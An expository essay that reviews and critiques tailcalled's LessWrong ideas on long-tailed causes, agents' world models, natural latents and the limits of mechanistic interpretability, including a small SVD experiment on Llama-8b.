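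Many psychological and competitive scores are logarithmic. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above has odds of 100 to 1, so equal steps in the rating multiply the odds by the same factor. Item response theory treats test scores similarly. tailcalled concluded that the bell curve of IQ scores is partly an artifact of the scale, because the odds of solving a hard problem rise exponentially with the score.

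Statistics can still help find large causes. The formula applies when the analyst has chosen logarithms, but anyone with complete records can add up the raw amounts and find the largest. This is close to what tailcalled recommended. They called such records "accounting data" and thought a small random sample would rarely replace them. In the lognormal example, a sample of 50 cases has a 60% chance of containing nobody from the top 1%.

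A reader who found the sequence intriguing but hard to grasp asked for a simulation in which the usual analysis goes wrong. tailcalled had considered making one but saw a problem with each version. A full simulation would be very long, a simple one might look arbitrary, and one that showed a single feature of the theory would get others wrong. tailcalled asked which the reader would prefer.

### One outcome's cause and the average effect

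Standard theories of causal inference treat causation as a function, X := f(Y), and are used to estimate how much X changes when Y does, which tailcalled called effect size estimation. Root cause analysis starts from an outcome that has already happened and is used to find what it mostly consists of. If the outcome is a sum of many contributions whose sizes vary by orders of magnitude, one or a few of them will make up most of it. tailcalled gave this as the reason people ask for "the" cause.

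tailcalled's example was depression in people with multiple sclerosis. Suppose that one person in 500 has the disease and that it raises their score on a depression scale by two standard deviations. Across the whole population, it would explain less than 1% of the variation in scores, and a study of average effects could reasonably ignore it. For a depressed patient who has the disease, it may be the most important fact. It is also easy to spot because it has many other symptoms. tailcalled assumed that treating the disease would help such a patient more than treating the depression alone.

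In principle, someone who knew f completely could find root causes by setting each input to zero and seeing how far the outcome falls. tailcalled argued that this fails in practice because it takes an extremely detailed model of the whole system, and because the real cause may not be one of the model's variables, but something from outside or an interaction between them. They suggested instead looking for the most extreme things in the system, or tracing the causes backwards from the outcome, which requires knowing only the relevant parts of f.

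This method also has trouble with causes that multiply. If a business is the product of an entrepreneur and an opportunity, removing either one removes the whole business, so each gets all the credit. tailcalled would name the interaction as the root cause. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of the two to look for or change. According to LDSL, the largest things in the world arise through this kind of multiplication.

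### Genes and gases

One commenter accepted that a few outliers dominate some distributions but thought genetics was different, because many variants with small effects add up and, by the central limit theorem, their sum follows a bell curve. tailcalled replied that even genetics is unclear, because traits appear more heritable than the variants found so far can explain, a gap known as missing heritability. Rare variants with large effects might fill the gap, and these would be sparse lognormals. tailcalled suggested that if rare variants turned out not to matter, genes might instead set off various processes in the body or in a person's life. The largest of these would dominate, and the measured trait would be roughly the logarithm of the result, so LDSL would apply to the processes rather than to the genes themselves.

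The commenter then offered gas as a cleaner example, because the velocities of its trillions of particles follow a bell curve with no outliers that matter. tailcalled answered that nobody makes a canister of gas by adding one atom at a time. Somebody compresses a reservoir or runs a chemical reaction, and tailcalled counted that event as the large, long-tailed cause. In nature, the equivalent cause is the Earth's gravity, which collected the atmosphere.

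This reply shifts from the particles in a gas to the events that put them there. An engineer can accurately calculate the pressure in a canister by averaging over the particles, without knowing where the gas came from. Nearly every bell curve has some earlier cause that varies by orders of magnitude, so the same reply could be made to any counterexample. The reply about genetics has a similar flaw, since it lets the theory hold whether or not rare variants matter. tailcalled also wrote that finding many factors in a root cause analysis is evidence that somebody framed the analysis badly.

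LDSL is therefore very hard to refute as a theory of "everything in life", which is how tailcalled described it. Narrower versions are easy to test. A company can check whether a few requests use most of its servers' time, and a hospital can check whether a few conditions account for most of its readmissions. These narrower versions will hold only in some places.

### Agents and the cube's scratches

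By mid-August 2024 tailcalled had applied the argument to agents. *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* describes the LessWrong community's usual picture of an agent, in which energy plays no part. The agent takes in information, updates a Bayesian model of the world, picks the action with the best expected result, and outputs information about that action.

tailcalled thought that such an agent would drown in detail. Consider one that learns about a set of solid cubes from video. Twelve numbers describe a cube's position, orientation, speed and spin, and they are nearly all that anyone wants to know. But the cubes also have scratches, and the light on them shifts from frame to frame. Most of the information in the video may be in those details, and a model that tries to capture as much information as possible will spend its effort there. Physically the details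 are tiny. A scratch displaces far less material than the cube contains. So tailcalled proposed that an agent's model should follow the energy in a system more closely than the information in its observations.

They recognized that a neural network trained on pictures has no direct access to the energy of what the pictures show. They wrote that the right training objective might solve this, but nobody had shown that it would. They also considered dropping the idea that agents deal only in information. People eat food and push on things, so they have contact with energy that a camera lacks.

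A commenter proposed interactive training for the same reason, arguing that children learn about blocks by stacking them and knocking them down. tailcalled replied that handling a cube also scratches it, and the scratches show up in later observations. Acting on objects helps an agent compare their sizes, but it doesn't ensure that the agent gives the larger things more weight.

Another reader thought the post was as far from the truth as possible. This reader argued that nobody cares about the huge amount of energy in the oceans because more than 99% of it is unavailable. The important quantity is free energy, which can do work and exists only in low-entropy states. Agents learn to notice such states quickly because doing so reduces their uncertainty with little effort. tailcalled agreed that free energy is especially important but doubted that rationalists pay it as much attention as the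 reader supposed. They added that free energy is cheap and hardly constrains a person with a power outlet and a snack cabinet.

That answer weakens the proposal. If total energy is the wrong measure and free energy is too abundant to matter much in daily life, an agent needs another way to decide what counts as large. Physical size doesn't work, because a few virus particles weigh almost nothing and can kill a person. tailcalled had faced a similar problem in LDSL, where they imagined a table contaminated with ebola and recommended describing the spill instead of each microbe. That works because the spill has large consequences, not because it contains much energy. tailcalled had been unsure whether to mean literal energy or something more metaphorical, such as "vitality".

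The cube example also counts more strongly against some agents than others. A system trained to predict every pixel has to model the scratches, but one trained to stack cubes can ignore them because they don't affect its success.

### The turn against Bayesianism

In LDSL, tailcalled wrote that Bayesian statistics has much the same bias toward common things as classical statistics. They thought a Bayesian might escape this bias by pursuing small chances of something very large, at the risk of falling for anyone who promises an enormous reward with a tiny probability. But they suspected that the preference for large causes has to come from outside probability theory. When a reader took their view to be that ideal reasoning takes too many resources and needs approximation, tailcalled objected that everybody approximates. They were criticizing how people judge approximations by how much information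 is lost, and said they had discovered that such measures don't work.

*Rationalist Gnosticism*, from 10 October 2024, turned this into a criticism of a whole outlook. The ancient Gnostics believed that an evil being had made the material world and that people could reach the good only through inner enlightenment. tailcalled saw something similar in rationalists who study Bayesian decision theory, economics and evolution more than business, ecology or social events. tailcalled wrote that such people start from common or informative factors when they should start from powerful ones. The post recommends paying attention to the sun, which supplies nearly all the energy that living things use. tailcalled expects Bayesian updating to be fundamentally biased toward the Gnostic outlook in any agent that is part of the world it models. The Gnostic habits listed in the post include modeling latent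 variables without looking for a material root cause, which tailcalled's own plan for prediction markets also does.

The criticism is fair against someone who treats every bit of information as equally valuable, but less so against Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent values information by how much it would improve its decisions. A large cause is then worth more study than a small one, such as a scratch. tailcalled acknowledged this approach in their post on agents but thought the derivations would be complex and was unsure what they would yield. On that reading, their objection is about how a limited mind should spend its attention, and Bayes' rule for updating probabilities could still be correct.

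### The causal backbone conjecture

On 17 August 2024 tailcalled tried to say more exactly what an agent has to model. They framed the answer as a possible selection theorem, a result about what agents are like inside, inferred from the fact that they survived or did well.

The argument starts from the universe's limited supply of mass, energy, space, time and perhaps money. Everything that happens uses some of these resources, and when causes push in opposite directions, the one with more tends to win. These contests have produced the sun, living things, companies such as NVIDIA and Saudi Aramco, and individuals such as Elon Musk. Influence over where resources go is long-tailed, so a few entities have an enormous effect, while nearly all the complexity in the world has almost none. Occasionally the distribution of resources shifts sharply, and those who depended on the old distribution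 and can't adapt die out or become much less important.

From this, tailcalled inferred a "universal backbone" of the paths along which resources flow and the entities that can redirect them. An agent that lasts must model the parts of the backbone that directly affect it. Because all the other agents are modeling the backbone too, its parts become tightly connected, so each agent also has reason to understand the biggest entities.

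Several of these steps are not rigorous. tailcalled said that the better-resourced cause wins "almost by definition", but this is a tautology if having more resources just means winning. If resources are defined separately, there are exceptions, such as a virus that kills an elephant. Surviving a shift also doesn't always require a model, since bacteria survive upheavals by being numerous and varied. The last step is incomplete too, because knowing a summary of a large cause's effects can be enough. A baker needs to know the price of electricity but can stay in business for decades without thinking about Saudi Aramco.

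tailcalled presented the conjecture as an alternative to John Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem. That theorem repairs a result from 1970 by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, whose title declared that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth pointed out that they had proved much less. They assumed a regulator that sees the system's state perfectly, and showed that if it is optimal and contains no needless randomness, its output depends only on that state. A device that merely copies its input could qualify. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that neither the original theorem nor Wentworth's first, simpler repair reveals anything about a regulator's internal structure. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with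 no model in sight, though they recover a similar idea in another form.

In Wentworth's stronger version, the regulator receives information in two rounds. It sees data X about a system S and stores a summary M. Later it learns Y, which determines what game it will play, and only then does it act. Wentworth assumed that the regulator plays optimally, that M contains no more information than it needs, and that the set of games is rich: whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, some game has a different best move for each. It follows that

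M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′)

so M is equivalent to the regulator's probabilities for S and deserves to be called a model.

Betting illustrates the role of the games. Suppose S is whether it rains tomorrow, and a bettor will later be offered a contract that pays $1 if it does. If the price could be anything from $0 to $1, the bettor has to remember the exact probability of rain, but if the price will certainly be 50 cents, the bettor only needs to remember whether rain is more likely than not.

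tailcalled's objection was to the richness assumption, which they called "extremely disastrously wrong". A rich set of games about the cubes would include one for every scratch, and the regulator would have to remember them all. This doesn't refute the theorem, which states its assumption openly. It amounts to saying that real agents play fewer games, mostly ones that depend on the flow of resources. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a related result, that agents which seek power efficiently must model the world because power means being able to win many different games. Wentworth replied that this was exactly the sort of theorem he would expect to hold. It would also connect the conjecture to tailcalled's earlier argument about common subtasks.

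*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a similar result. It considers an agent that still performs well after its environment changes, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. If the agent makes the best decision under every mixture of such changes, an observer can reconstruct the causal structure of its environment from its decisions alone, except in some finely tuned cases. The observer varies the mixture and notes where the agent's choice switches. Each switch determines a probability, much as the price at which a bettor stops buying reveals the bettor's estimate.

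This theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in its environment. But it partly answers tailcalled's complaint, because the reconstruction covers only variables that influence the agent's goal and so leaves out harmless scratches. Richens and Everitt also allowed the agent to fall slightly short of the best result. When the shortfall is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may disappear from the model. An imperfect agent can therefore manage with the larger causes, as tailcalled thought, although "large" here means having a large effect on the agent's goal.

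The proof assumes that the agent's decisions don't alter the part of the environment that determines its success. Diagnosis can satisfy this assumption, but moving resources around does not, and tailcalled's conjecture is about agents that move resources. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar result for agents that pursue goals in an environment their actions change. It also proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't have to learn how its actions change the world, so a formal version of the conjecture would probably have to assume agents that plan further ahead.

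The causal backbone conjecture has no formal statement or proof. Stating it formally would first require a definition of resources that doesn't depend on who wins. When tailcalled posted the conjecture, they described *Linear Diffusion of Sparse Lognormals* as unfinished, explaining that they had run out of posts written in advance. In December 2026 the sequence was still marked "temporarily on halt" on its page.

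## Natural abstractions and what can be found inside a neural network

Besides the Gooder Regulator Theorem, John Wentworth has worked on whether different minds that model the same world end up with the same concepts. According to Wentworth, abstracting a part of the world usually means keeping only the information about it that is relevant far away. A driver who sees a truck coming needs its position and speed, and can ignore the layout of its engine. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts work this way, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones.

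Alignment researchers care about natural abstractions because two minds can make the same predictions without sharing any internal concepts. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Their predictions match, yet Bob's network may contain nothing that corresponds to the die's bias. Similarly, an AI meant to protect patients might predict everything people observe about patients without having their concept of a patient. If it does share the concept, developers could in principle find it inside the AI, check it and train the AI to act on it.

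### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when Alice can be sure that her concept has an equivalent in Bob's model. They assumed that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of what they observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each of them has latent variables that account for every connection between the two parts. Alice's latent variable Λ is then certain to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's are, exactly when it meets two conditions:

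P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) (mediation)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) (redundancy)

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. Redundancy means that an observer can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the idea with an art project. Alice draws random purple and green lines. She copies her picture without the purple lines and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture, and once they know them, Alice's purple lines give no further information about Bob's. The green lines are therefore a natural latent. Alice's whole picture isn't one, because her purple lines can't be recovered from Bob's picture. A single green line isn't one either, because the two pictures still have the other green lines in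 common.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too, which gives redundancy. Conversely, Bob's variable must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a natural latent consists of such information.

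The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. Given one batch of flips, the uncertainty about the majority in the other is only 0.058 bits on average, and most of it comes from cases where the coin is close to fair. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias can work out the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

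Factor analysis and tailcalled's prediction markets both assume mediation, but redundancy requires more. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance in the underlying ability unexplained, so it can't determine that ability. A hundred tests with loadings of 0.7 would together give an estimate that correlates with the ability at 0.995. If a single factor explains the scores, general intelligence is close to a natural latent over two large batteries of tests but far from one over two single tests.

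Many sets of variables have no natural latent. A looser kind of natural latent also exists, which Alice can compute from Bob's variables only with some added noise. In the post that introduced *Natural Latents*, the researchers announced a proof that an approximate latent of the looser kind implies one of the strict kind, but then added that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

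### The "fractal of latents"

An earlier version of the translation argument appeared in October 2024 as *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*. A commenter objected that natural latents don't "zoom in to what really matters". The commenter was very probably tailcalled, who had used almost the same phrase in *The Causal Backbone Conjecture* that August. The comment argued that real agents have a "fractal of latents" to deal with the world's complexity, and that anyone interested in communication or alignment wants to ignore nearly all of them. It compared most agents to species of microbes too obscure and weak to matter.

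One of the researchers behind the post called this a good summary of a point the commenter had made less clearly before, and replied that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. The features cats share are spread over all the world's cats, whereas one cat's genome is spread only over that cat's cells. An agent should therefore expect the shared features to be more relevant, unless it knows it will often be near that particular cat.

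The commenter replied that cats' total effect on the ecosystem may matter more than what they have in common. A mouse has to avoid cats every time and find cheese, without being distracted by dust.

The dust is a good counterexample because it takes up far more of a mouse's surroundings than cats do, so a rule based on volume would rank dust above cats. The researcher did allow an agent's own circumstances to override the rule, but then it is those circumstances that pick out the cat.

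The 2025 paper doesn't answer the objection. Wentworth and Lorell showed that a natural latent contains everything an observer could learn from either part of the world alone. If the two parts are the halves of tailcalled's video of cubes, a scratch clearly visible in both belongs to the natural latent just as a cube's size does. They also argued that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are connected. This argument gives a reason to expect different minds to share concepts, but it doesn't rank those concepts by importance.

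Research on why larger AI models perform better supports the other half of the objection, that there are a huge number of latents. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the steady improvement to natural datasets, which contain ever rarer features whose frequencies follow a power law. If that is right, larger networks learn more of these features, and the important ones become harder to pick out.

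Even a concept that people and an AI share could be hard to locate. *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's program, points out that the theorems don't establish how a mind stores its concepts. The critics thought experiments on neural networks were already making progress on whether different networks learn the same features. They were unsure whether the natural abstractions program had come much closer to a major test in two years. The response was that plenty of informal evidence supports a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details still unsettled, it is hard to know what an experiment measures.

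### Removing directions from Llama-8b

tailcalled did look inside a network. Llama-8b is a language model from Meta with publicly available weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it maintains a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to this list twice. The attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step then processes each token separately. tailcalled called these additions "writes" and wanted to know how much of the 4,096-dimensional space they use. If 100 dimensions were enough, researchers could study a far simpler network.

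tailcalled stacked the writes as the rows of a matrix M and applied singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

M = s₁(u₁ ⊗ v₁) + s₂(u₂ ⊗ v₂) + …

Each v is a direction in the residual stream, at right angles to the others. The matching u gives how much each write uses that direction. The singular value, s, is the direction's overall strength. If every write were a multiple of the same vector, one term would reproduce the whole matrix.

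The first prompt was "I believe the meaning of life is", and Llama continued with advice about happiness. This took 2,272 writes. Two directions were much stronger than the rest, but most of the others were too strong to dismiss. tailcalled then reran the model with the weaker directions removed from every write, and measured the probability it gave to its original text. With fewer than about 300 directions kept, the probability was low and erratic. From 300 to 1,500, it stayed low while the writes grew enormously, apparently because the removal had disabled something that normally restrains them. The probability recovered only between about 1,500 and 2,000 directions.

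Even then, a set of 1,886 directions was enough to recover one continuation of the prompt, but when tailcalled had the reduced model write a new one, the output was incoherent, beginning "to find happy. We is the meaning of life."

Three other prompts needed more directions: 2,518 for translating English words into French, 2,696 for a message congratulating a team and 3,329 for an explanation of relativity. tailcalled had hoped to find some general-purpose directions and some specific to each task. Instead, the overlap between any two prompts was within about 1% of what random choice would produce, which tailcalled described as close to the worst case. For translation and relativity, random choice would produce an overlap of about 2,046 dimensions, within a possible range of 1,751 to 2,518.

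They later found that a bug had left the feed-forward writes out of the decomposition. The number of writes fits this, since Llama-8b has 32 layers and 2,272 is 32 × 71, or one write per layer for 71 tokens. The directions therefore describe only the attention half of the model's writes, on four prompts. A longer answer to the same prompt might also have needed more directions, since a matrix with 2,272 rows can't yield more than 2,272.

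The method also can't show whether individual concepts are spread out. Many interpretability researchers think networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which the researchers call superposition. Singular value decomposition returns only directions at right angles to each other, and here it returns at most 4,096. A network that gave every concept its own direction could still produce tailcalled's result if the text used enough concepts.

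### "Shards" and the king

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations. *The Story So Far*, an account on Astral Codex Ten, describes the practical hope of finding the circuits responsible for problems such as dishonesty and then redesigning them. In September 2024 tailcalled argued that this research was unlikely to succeed.

The argument begins with a myth in which a beam of sunlight shatters the world into shards such as plants, animals, farmers, bandits, kings and money. tailcalled thought it would be perverse to explain a king by his molecules when kings arise from conflicts between farmers and bandits. A king's molecules hold little information about his role, and that information is spread so widely among them that an observer who missed a small fraction of them could lose it.

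tailcalled expected the same of neural networks. Kings affect the world in many ways, and people write about some of those effects. Each text changes the network slightly during training and leaves an imprint, and tailcalled saw no reason for the imprints to gather in one place. A model can talk sensibly about kings because many separate imprints work together. tailcalled concluded that studying a network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, was "pretty doomed". They suggested studying how the training data shape the network, or how different companies' alignment methods change a model's character. They also conceded that future designs might have more concentrated representations.

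One reader replied that a concept can be scattered across neurons and layers and still be simple in another representation of the weights, one that follows the structure of the algorithm the network has learned. tailcalled answered that much of what a language model does happens outside a single pass through the network, because even writing a sentence requires feeding each new token back in. Another participant called that a reasonable but different argument. It limits what researchers can learn from a single pass, but it doesn't show that the pass has no simple description.

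Another reply accepted the claim for weights but rejected it for activations. A king's role matters in some situations, such as when farmers meet bandits, but not in others, such as when the tide is coming in. A network benefits from telling these situations apart, and many later inferences depend on the distinction. Training should therefore favor one shared signal over many incomplete copies.

In response, tailcalled distinguished between the causes of kings, a king's whole effect on the kingdom, his physical body, and symbols such as the word "king". They granted that models represent the symbols, and that researchers could quite plausibly find a direction in the activations that tracks talk of conflict between farmers and bandits. But they insisted that models "absolutely do not have" a representation of the king's whole effect, because the training data contain only scattered pieces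 of it.

If a single direction tracks such talk, activations can be localized, so by this point tailcalled was mainly arguing that what researchers find there is superficial. tailcalled made the same claim about sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few active features from a large learned set. When a reader mentioned the abstract features that Anthropic had found in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, tailcalled answered that these were features of text and not of reality.

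Tailcalled didn't give the test that this distinction needs. Researchers could look for a feature that responds to a weak king and check whether changing it changes what the model predicts about taxes, banditry and harvests. If so, the feature would be hard to dismiss as a mere symbol.

Another commenter compared interpretability research to Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's first look at bacteria through a microscope. tailcalled replied that cells are influential because they multiply, as when mold turns food into more mold, and doubted that interpretability researchers had found anything similar. This reply applies the standard of tailcalled's lognormal theory. A reliable signal would still be useful for checking a model for dishonesty, even if it never multiplied.

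### Concentrated or spread out

Later evidence bears on tailcalled's claim about the weights, the part that had met the least resistance. According to *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on an already trained language model changes its weights very sparsely, leaving most of them unchanged. This counts against the idea that all training leaves widely scattered imprints. It is weaker evidence about kings, because models learn about kings mainly in the earlier stage, when they are trained to predict huge amounts of text. Many researchers expect reinforcement learning mostly to strengthen or weaken circuits that already exist.

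Other researchers have tried what the first reader suggested. They split a language model's weights into simple subcomponents and trace how sequences of these subcomponents produce the output for a particular input. The subcomponents don't have to match single neurons or layers, so the method can find structure that looks scattered in the original weights. They describe the method as a basis for further analysis, and much of the network remains unexplained.

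The training data can also reveal structure. A commenter on tailcalled's post cited work in which Eric Michaud and colleagues grouped pieces of text by how each would change a model's weights, to divide the model's behavior into distinct skills. tailcalled had considered this kind of grouping but thought it would take an enormous amount of computation and that the results would be as fragmented as the data. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that the frequencies with which the text requires these skills follow a power law. In their theory, networks learn the most frequently used skills first. tailcalled could accept this result and still object, because they think the most common things are often not the most important.

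tailcalled's doubts about usefulness have held up better. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although these had been their leading approach. The article blames the field's lack of results on a flawed basic assumption. A month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. DeepMind's decision is evidence about the value of one tool. Features can be concentrated and easy to find without helping anyone make a model safer.
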